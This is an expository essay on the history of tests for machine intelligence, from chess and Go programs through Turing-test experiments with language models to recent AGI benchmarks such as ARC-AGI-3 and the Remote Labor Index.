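In a 1958 paper, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Good players plan ahead, judge positions and learn from their mistakes, so it seemed natural that a good program would have to do the same. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds and formal systems, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

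Claude Shannon had been more careful in a 1950 paper on computer chess. He noted that people generally thought skilful play required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanical or to "further restrict" their concept of thinking.

Shannon also described the method that eventually won:

1. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a certain depth.
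2. It scores each position at the end of these lines with a formula that counts pieces and weighs such things as the safety of the king.
3. It works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best option, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means examining 35⁸, or about 2.25 trillion, positions. Programmers later found that they could safely ignore many lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. At best this reduces the number to roughly its square root, about 1.5 million.

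IBM's Deep Blue had 480 chips built only for chess and could examine up to 200 million positions a second. It scored each position using a formula that covered about 8,000 features. Engineers tuned the formula largely by hand, with help from grandmasters. Garry Kasparov beat it 4–2 in February 1996. In May 1997 an improved version beat him 3½–2½ in New York, thirty years after the deadline Simon had set.

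*Newsweek* advertised the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", but few people who understood how Deep Blue worked thought it was generally intelligent. IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Kasparov wrote in 1996, after losing a game to the earlier version, that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table", but by 2010 he was comparing Deep Blue's intelligence to an alarm clock's.

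Hofstadter also changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told *The New York Times* around the time of the 1996 match. He now believed that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A year later the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison in the same newspaper to argue the opposite. He said that denying that Deep Blue really thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane really flies. The two men agreed about what the machine did, so another match could not have settled their disagreement.

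John McCarthy had hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly did for genetics, as a simple case that revealed general principles. In 1997 he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. The contest rewarded faster hardware, and Deep Blue's speed was useful only for chess.

### Go

In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, *The New York Times* presented Go as a better test than chess. Its reporter, George Johnson, wrote that if a computer beat a human Go champion, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player, told him this might take a hundred years or more.

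Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so a program looking eight moves ahead has to consider nearly seven million times as many positions as in chess. Scoring those positions was an even bigger obstacle. A chess formula can start by counting the pieces, but the value of a Go stone depends on other stones all over the board, and strong players often can't explain how they judge it except to call it intuition. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that it might take another ten years for a program to beat a top professional.

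DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. One network was trained to suggest moves on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The search could then concentrate on promising moves and did not need a hand-written formula to judge positions.

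AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, watched those games and expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would play about one time in 10,000. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but Lee later said it had convinced him that the program was creative.

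Within days of AlphaGo's win, the South Korean government announced about $860 million of spending on AI research. People plainly thought the result mattered, but they treated it as a sign of where the technology was heading. AlphaGo couldn't play chess. Two versions later, in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, though it had to train separately for each.

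Critics could no longer say that the machine had merely calculated faster, because it had learned something that functioned like a player's intuition. But it had not learned everything a person would learn in reaching the same level of play. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program of the same general type. Their program won more than 97% of its games by letting KataGo surround a group of stones and then encircling KataGo's surrounding stones, a danger that even a modest human player would notice. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

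### The Turing test and its arithmetic

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in another room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most modern versions, the interrogator has to say which of two players is a person and which is a machine.

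Turing's famous numbers, five minutes of questioning and a 70% chance of a correct identification, come from his forecast for about the year 2000. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that they were never part of his criterion, though organisers have often used them as a pass mark. The pass mark is low, because a machine can meet it by being picked as the human in 30% of games, whereas an interrogator who tossed a coin would pick it in 50%. Turing's forecast would come true even if interrogators saw through the machine in 40% of games and guessed in the rest. They would be right in that 40% and in half of the remaining 60%, which makes 70% overall.

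A stricter standard is 50%, at which interrogators can't tell the machine from the human. Turing's own criterion also requires running the game with a man and a woman, for comparison. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports such games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where interrogators were right in 16 of 37, or 43%. A machine would have to win 57% of its games to match those men, although with so few games the true figure could easily be 50%.

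### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The Loebner Prize, held annually from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot. The organisers also offered $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game and $100,000 for one that also passed with a robot body. Nobody won either prize. Marvin Minsky disliked the contest so much that he offered $100 to anyone who could persuade its founder to abolish it.

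Even the first contest showed how much a pass depends on the judges. Each conversation kept to a single topic. Five of the ten judges thought the winning program, which specialised in whimsical remarks, was a person, and three thought a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare was a computer.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. In five-minute conversations, it had convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human, just above the 30% Turing had forecast. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave it an excuse for bad English and ignorance. Marcus recalls in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that its replies were largely canned and that it changed the subject whenever it couldn't handle a question. A decade later, he judged that it had contributed nothing of lasting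 value to AI.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a much better test and released the results in spring 2025. They recruited 126 of the university's undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and randomly assigned them to be interrogators or human witnesses. Each participant completed eight rounds, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026). The interrogator chatted with a human witness and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person.

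The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns key words in a typed remark into stock replies. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMA two kinds of instructions. In one, they told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In the other, the "persona" prompt, they told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

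With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, significantly more often than they picked the real people. They picked LLaMA in 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Those rates would still have met Turing's forecast, but not the stricter standard.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that most interrogators made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to trust witnesses who made typing errors or didn't know things. Bergen concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He also thought the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take.

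### Later tests

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026, along with a replication in which 205 new participants had fifteen minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the replication used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games with the persona prompt.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They set no time limit, kept participants in controlled rooms and excluded students of computer science and philosophy. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. The team suggested that five-minute limits might explain the earlier passes, but this seems weak because game length had no significant effect on accuracy in their own data, and the models in the fifteen-minute replication still passed. The results more likely differ because Temtsin's team used a model from 2023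 and told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences.

A test in Finland supports this view. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model had also written its own persona prompt from the instructions for human players, which suggests that newer models can work out what Bergen's models could not. The researchers did help by telling it to match the length of the human's answers. Thirty-six games were also too few to rule out the possibility that judges are right about two-thirds of the time.

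| Test | Time | System | Picked as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| | | LLaMA with persona | 56% |
| | | LLaMA without persona | 38% |
| | | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| | | ELIZA | 23% |
| | | GPT-4o without persona | 21% |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
| | | LLaMA with persona | 56% |
| | | ELIZA | 17% |
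| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit | ChatGPT 5.2 | 44%, with 8% undecided |

In Finland, judges most often tried to identify the machine by its language, which was one of the least effective methods. Judges who did this often took slang as a sign of a human, and were wrong more often than right. Those who probed the known weaknesses of language models did better, which shows that judges can fail to identify a machine even when it has weaknesses they could detect.

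Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues tested this directly in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), asking people and GPT-5 to explain short stories about irony, deception and misunderstanding. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors told the two sets of answers apart with about 92% accuracy, while human judges did only modestly better than chance. Hager and colleagues found something similar in Jones and Bergen's transcripts. Human judges were right about 40% of the time when the machine had a persona, but GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right in 89% of all pairs. Current models pass because people miss differences that software can still detect.

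It is also hard to say when a machine first passed. It could be 2014 by the standard of Turing's forecast, if Eugene Goostman counts. In "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game with more than 1.5 million players, people correctly identified bots only 60% of the time, but they had only two minutes. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports an experiment in which interrogators talked to one witness at a time and judged GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real people 71%. The three-party result came later, in 2025. Temtsin and colleagues think that no machine has passed yet.

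### How people took the news

The press reported the 2025 result prominently, at least in science sections. Live Science published *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test*, and Popular Science published *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* In October, *Nature* published *AI language models killed the Turing test*, which discussed whether the test needed a replacement at all.

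Specialists were less impressed. Marcus called the test a measure of human gullibility and said that fooling people for a few minutes was very different from fooling a trained judge for hours. He also said that ChatGPT lost to ELIZA without the persona. GPT-4o did lose, by two percentage points, but GPT-4.5 beat ELIZA comfortably. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that it was too early to say AI had passed.

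The same October, researchers met at the Royal Society in London to mark 75 years since Turing's paper. According to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM, they agreed that the test should be retired because people are too easy to fool. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Sarah Dillon said that passing proved only that a machine could imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. Even Marcus accepted that language models "pretty arguably, do pass".

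The result made the news again when the journal version appeared in 2026. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reported the 73% figure for GPT-4.5, which was by then more than a year old. *The Week* ran *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) in a series called "Under the Radar". The blogger Scott Alexander had foreseen this kind of reception in 2024, when he wrote that nobody had given modern language models a full Turing test but that "nothing hinges on whether they do" (quoted in *Turing test*, a wiki about his blog).

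### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Complaints about it are nearly as old as the field. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who later worked at Apple, dated his version to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter printed it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and named it Tesler's Theorem. The new wording changed the subject from what people mean by intelligence to what they call AI, a branch of engineering. McCarthy reportedly also complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more.

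Turing had offered an explanation in a 1948 report. He thought people see intelligence in a thing partly because they can't explain or predict what it does. So one observer might think a machine was intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, did not. On this account, Deep Blue would have seemed less intelligent once IBM explained how it worked.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a related effect in experiments published in 2023. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to personality, morality and relationships, which people see as beyond machines.

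This is good evidence that news about AI changes how people describe themselves. It is weaker evidence about chess or the Turing test, because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology raises the question of whether people will keep finding such distinctions as machines gain more abilities or simply get used to sharing them.

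### Problems that were supposed to need everything

Some researchers tried to choose tests that a narrow program couldn't pass. In the 1980s, the AI researcher Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for a problem that a machine could solve only if it had general intelligence. She based it on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. An efficient method for solving any NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in a large class efficiently, which mathematicians can prove by showing how to convert one problem into another. Similarly, anyone who solved one AI-complete problem was supposed to have solved them all.

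The usual candidates were vision, understanding language and translation. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that good translation would need general knowledge and the ability to use it. In his example, a child finds his toy box, and the next sentence reads "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that the pen is a playpen only because she knows how big boxes and pens are. Other sentences could depend on almost any fact about the world.

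Nobody has proved that any practical problem is AI-complete, meaning that solving it requires general intelligence, because nobody has defined general intelligence precisely. Language models now translate well, so either translation never needed general intelligence or these models have a good deal of it. Calling translation AI-complete doesn't help anyone decide which.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed the Turing test as the defining case. That makes sense if the interrogator is demanding. A conversation can be about anything, so an interrogator could ask the machine to prove a theorem, solve a legal problem or explain a joke. A machine that always answered as well as a person would have a person's range. As Hager and colleagues note, Jones and Bergen's interrogators often tried to catch the machine out. But most of them made small talk, which tests little of that range.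 They also tended to believe that witnesses who didn't know things were human, so a machine that displayed its knowledge might have given itself away.

### Moved goalposts or bad markers?

One reading of this history is that people change the standard for intelligence after machines meet it because they want to remain special. The strongest evidence for this is circular reasoning about the Turing test. The New York Review of Books describes people who conclude that, since chatbots clearly don't have humanlike intelligence, the test must be unreliable. Anyone who reasons this way will reject every test that a machine passes. Santoro and Monin's results suggest that people do want to remain special.

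The other reading is that people learned from each success that the marker was a less reliable sign of general intelligence than they had thought. Skill at chess had seemed a good sign because a person who has it can also hold a conversation, plan a journey or pick up draughts in an afternoon. Deep Blue could play chess but do none of these other things, so the inference from chess skill to general intelligence was wrong for machines, and people who dropped it were learning from the evidence.

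Critics who accepted a marker until a machine met it may have been protecting something. Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in this way, though he said so openly and gave a reason. But the main objections to the Turing test were made long before machines passed it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no intelligence. Marcus quotes Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the test was "not a sensible goal" for the field.

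A second check is what else the winning machine can do. This supports the view that chess was a bad marker of intelligence in Deep Blue's case, and it supports the same view of Go nearly as strongly in AlphaGo's. It gives much less reason to dismiss language models, which can also write programs, translate and answer questions on most subjects. Bergen thinks the Turing test has stopped being about "raw brainpower" because AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people can. Critics can still reject the test as a measure of that ability, but they can't say that the systems that pass it can do nothing else.

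Psychologists could also test the motive directly. They could show people the same chess games, proofs or conversations, tell half of them that a person produced the work and the other half that a machine did, and ask how much intelligence it required. If the ratings were lower for the machine, people would be judging the author rather than the work. The test would be fair only if people rated the task itself, because it is reasonable to infer more about a person's other abilities than about a machine's.

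William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in January 2026 that whether people take a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. If he is right, a change in how people use words, of the kind Turing forecast, would matter more than any score. But a simpler way for people to check whether they are being consistent is to write down in advance what would convince them.

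In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules require three judges to interview the machine and three people for two hours each. The machine must fool at least two of the judges and also rank well when the judges order all four by how human they seem. Kapor, who bet against the machine, would lose if one passed on those terms, even if he had decided by then that the test measures nothing important.

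## Which tests were designed to detect general ability, and what do they show?

Kurzweil and Kapor's bet covers only conversation. Other people have proposed tests of general ability, using tasks they hoped would be too varied or too unfamiliar for a narrow system. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, compares many of these proposals with what one current model has done. It starts from the premise that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

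### Coffee, a degree and a job

The coffee test is usually attributed to Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. In Scientific American's wording, AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The machine has to find the kitchen, search the cupboards and work out how an unfamiliar coffee maker operates. Anyone watching can score the test, but it doesn't specify how many homes the machine must visit or how often it may fail.

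That omission matters more now that robots are getting close to passing. Figure, a Californian robotics company, tested its humanoid robot in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it tidied living rooms, made beds, and folded towels and put them away. It completed 56% of the tasks from start to finish, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. A robot that succeeded at making coffee 56% of the time would pass more often than not on a single try, but it would succeed in ten homes in a row only about once in 330 attempts.

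Another company, Sunday Robotics, has a wheeled robot called Memo that folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with a 99.1% success rate. An earlier version made an espresso in a demonstration. But News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026) reported at the end of July that the company did not yet consider coffee-making reliable enough to count as solved.

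Language models can also steer robots. In a system from Stanford and Caltech, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, directed a small humanoid robot around an unfamiliar kitchen. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the robot gathered bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk. It was not asked to make coffee, and the researchers had shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.

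Results were weaker in a broader simulated test, in which nine language models each controlled a virtual humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that no model got any laundry into the washing machine. She also describes an experiment with real robot arms in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version.

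Passing the coffee test would be weaker evidence of AGI than it sounds, because the first robot to pass may be able to do only a dozen chores. The robotics company Sunday, for example, adds skills to its robot Memo one at a time. Many definitions of AGI also leave out physical skills, and under those, failing the test would not count against a machine.

Ben Goertzel's robot student test covers much more. He wrote in *New Scientist* in 2012 that he would accept a machine as a human-level AGI when it could enrol in a human university, take classes the same way people do and get its degree. The university's own examiners would grade it. Language models have been passing individual exams since GPT-4, but a degree takes years, and a student has to remember the first year's courses in the third. Nobody seems to have put a model through a degree on those terms.

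Nils Nilsson, the AI researcher and historian, proposed the employment test in 2005 in an article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He thought a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. The scoring has three steps:

1. List the jobs at which people work.
2. For each job, decide whether a machine could do it acceptably.
3. Divide the number it could do by the number on the list.

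Nilsson argued that machines with real human-level AI could do most paid work. He did not require employers to have replaced anyone, so his test measures ability rather than economic change.

The score depends heavily on what the scorer counts. A machine that could do 90% of the tasks in every job, but not all the tasks in any job, would score 90% if the scorer counted tasks and zero if the scorer counted whole jobs. The scorer must also decide whether to weight jobs by their number of workers, so that nursing counts for more than piano tuning. Nilsson wanted one system that could learn any of thousands of jobs. A thousand specialised machines could get the same score, so a high score is a sign of general intelligence only if a single system achieved it.

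Nobody has run the whole employment test, but the Remote Labor Index covers a small part of it. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and people compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The agent's score is the share of projects in which they judge its work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

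This is a very large improvement in thirteen months, but the projects are all digital, and each comes with a finished brief. Freelancers also have to find clients, ask what they want and deal with their changes of mind, so the result doesn't mean that a machine can do 41% of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues set no score that would count as AGI.

### Learning something new

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice on similar tasks. He defined intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent.

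His test of this idea, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured squares on a grid. The solver sees a few examples in which one pattern turns into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new pattern. Each puzzle has a different rule, but all rely only on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the tests, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version. For the harder second version, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved.

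Machines have now caught up on both versions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second. The foundation also runs a contest in which programs must work offline, and it reserved the grand prize for a score of 85% on the second version. The 2025 winner scored 24% after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later and the best reached 91.25%.

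ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the human baseline is divided by the number of actions the machine took, and the result is squared, up to a maximum of 1:

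level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline player therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. The score counts only actions that change the game, so thinking does not lower it.

At launch every leading model scored below 1%. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within months:

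| 2026 | Model | Standard interface | Interface that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

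### Why one model got two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test. During a game, the harness repeatedly sends the model the current state, and the model replies with its next move. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning and condense the older parts of a long session.

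ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six settings of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, where the lowest score came from a run with reasoning effort set to "none". Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra far more than reasoning more about each move.

There had already been a similar argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It officially scored 7.8% because the harness discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI replied that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it.

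ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the human players kept their memories between turns, so the 99.9% score seems the fairer comparison with people. The adapter also gives the model no hints about the games, unlike a harness that researchers had written by hand for a particular game. With one of those handwritten harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

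With the adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. The comparison slightly favours Astra because the September baseline was the median player among those who finished a level. The Decoder's account of the launch describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to beat.

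Astra was also expensive. Its best run cost $18,817. Even if that run included all 135 games, it cost about $139 a game, roughly eleven times what ARC Prize paid its human players for each attempt. Chollet's definition concerns experience rather than money, so the expense doesn't count against Astra there, but it would matter to an employer choosing between Astra and a person.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It called Astra's results a major milestone and "a noticeable step-function change" but declined to call the model AGI. It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events, unlike most of the situations in which people learn. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era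 is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that because AGI is general, there will probably never be a single test for it.

Results on the Remote Labor Index support the refusal. Astra learned almost every game in ARC-AGI-3, but it matched the professional on only about one in five of the index's freelance projects. If quick learning in small games carried over to everything else, the two figures should be much closer.

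In December 2024 Chollet suggested another way to recognise AGI. He wrote that people will know it is here when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The sign would be repeated failure to design such tasks, rather than a particular score. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027, which Faisal reports will require new ideas. It will fit Chollet's criterion only if ordinary people find its tasks easy. Otherwise it will test an ability most people lack, and a machine could fail it while still matching them.

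### Turning an uneven profile into a level or a score

DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" said that "Competent" performance (the 50th percentile of skilled adults) across a wide range of tasks came closest to what many people already meant by AGI. No public system had reached that level at the time.

Astra's results show why it is hard to say whether any system has reached the Competent level since. Astra beat the median player at most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but those players were members of the public, not skilled adults. It usually fell short on the freelance projects, which use a professional standard. In mathematics it is far above most professionals, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. An assessor could place Astra below Competent or well above it, depending on which of these tasks they count as typical.

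Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri of the research company Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI, using the company's own criteria of learning, collaboration and tool-building. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* notes that the analysts conceded that the learning they saw lasted only for a session, the collaboration was still unreliable, and their category assumes close human supervision.

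*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has a percentage instead of levels. Each of its ten abilities is worth 10 points and breaks down into smaller ones, so general knowledge, for example, consists of five parts worth 2 points each. Anyone can do the marking by hand with suitable test questions. A system with 100% is AGI. The paper, from October 2025, scored two models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
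|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total is a simple sum, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 without any improvement in storing memories, retrieving them or working quickly. A model with full marks everywhere else but no ability to form lasting memories would score 90%, which suggests near-human ability, even though a person with that impairment would need constant care.

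Other ways of averaging penalise weaknesses more heavily. The geometric mean, for instance, is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its overall score zero. If it gained one point for storing memories, its geometric mean would rise to about 49%, while its plain total would rise only from 57% to 58%. Neither method is obviously right, but the plain sum doesn't change so sharply when one score changes slightly.

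The choice makes no difference at the threshold, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in everything. It is therefore misleading to read GPT-5's score as "57% of the way to AGI". The remaining points could be much harder to gain than those already gained, or one new method for storing memories could supply many of them together. It is also doubtful that most well-educated adults would get full marks, since plenty of them forget stories, can't hold a beat or remember little calculus.

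GPT-5 is the newest model in the paper, so the 57% doesn't describe later models. They would probably do better at on-the-spot reasoning, which includes working out unstated rules from feedback, as players of ARC-AGI-3 must. Their ability to store memories may have improved less. The Forrester analysts found learning only within a session, and Astra did much worse at the games when it had to rely on its own notes.

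### Judges, lists and bets

Developers can prepare for fixed tests, and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, complains that they tune their models, at least indirectly, to published questions. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) therefore proposes a "Turing-AGI test" with no fixed questions. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work and reveals none of it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

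In 2012, Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato proposed the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a test for machines with bodies. Engineers know which objects are in the room but not what the examiner will ask the machine to do with them. The machine counts as generally intelligent only if it can pass any test that somebody could build from those objects.

Secrecy makes both tests harder to prepare for, but Ng's still tests a machine on only one job, such as call-centre work. A machine that could do half of all office jobs would pass half the time if the judge chose at random, and every time if the judge chose only from the half it could do. A convincing version would need many judges and many jobs, with professionals doing the same work for comparison, which would be expensive. Ng thought it would be good if every system failed, because this would reduce the hype about AGI.

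Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, took a different approach at the end of 2024. They bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Brundage bet that it would. The tasks are:

- follow a new film and explain its characters and plot twists
- do the same for a new novel
- write biographies and obituaries without inventing anything
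- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check

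The last four tasks, the legal briefs and the program are far beyond most people, so an ordinary adult would probably manage four of the ten. The list is therefore a poor definition of human-level ability, but it is a good test of whether one technology can do very different things. Marcus wins if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If the judges decide that its books, screenplays and scientific discoveries all fall short, he wins even if it does everything else perfectly.

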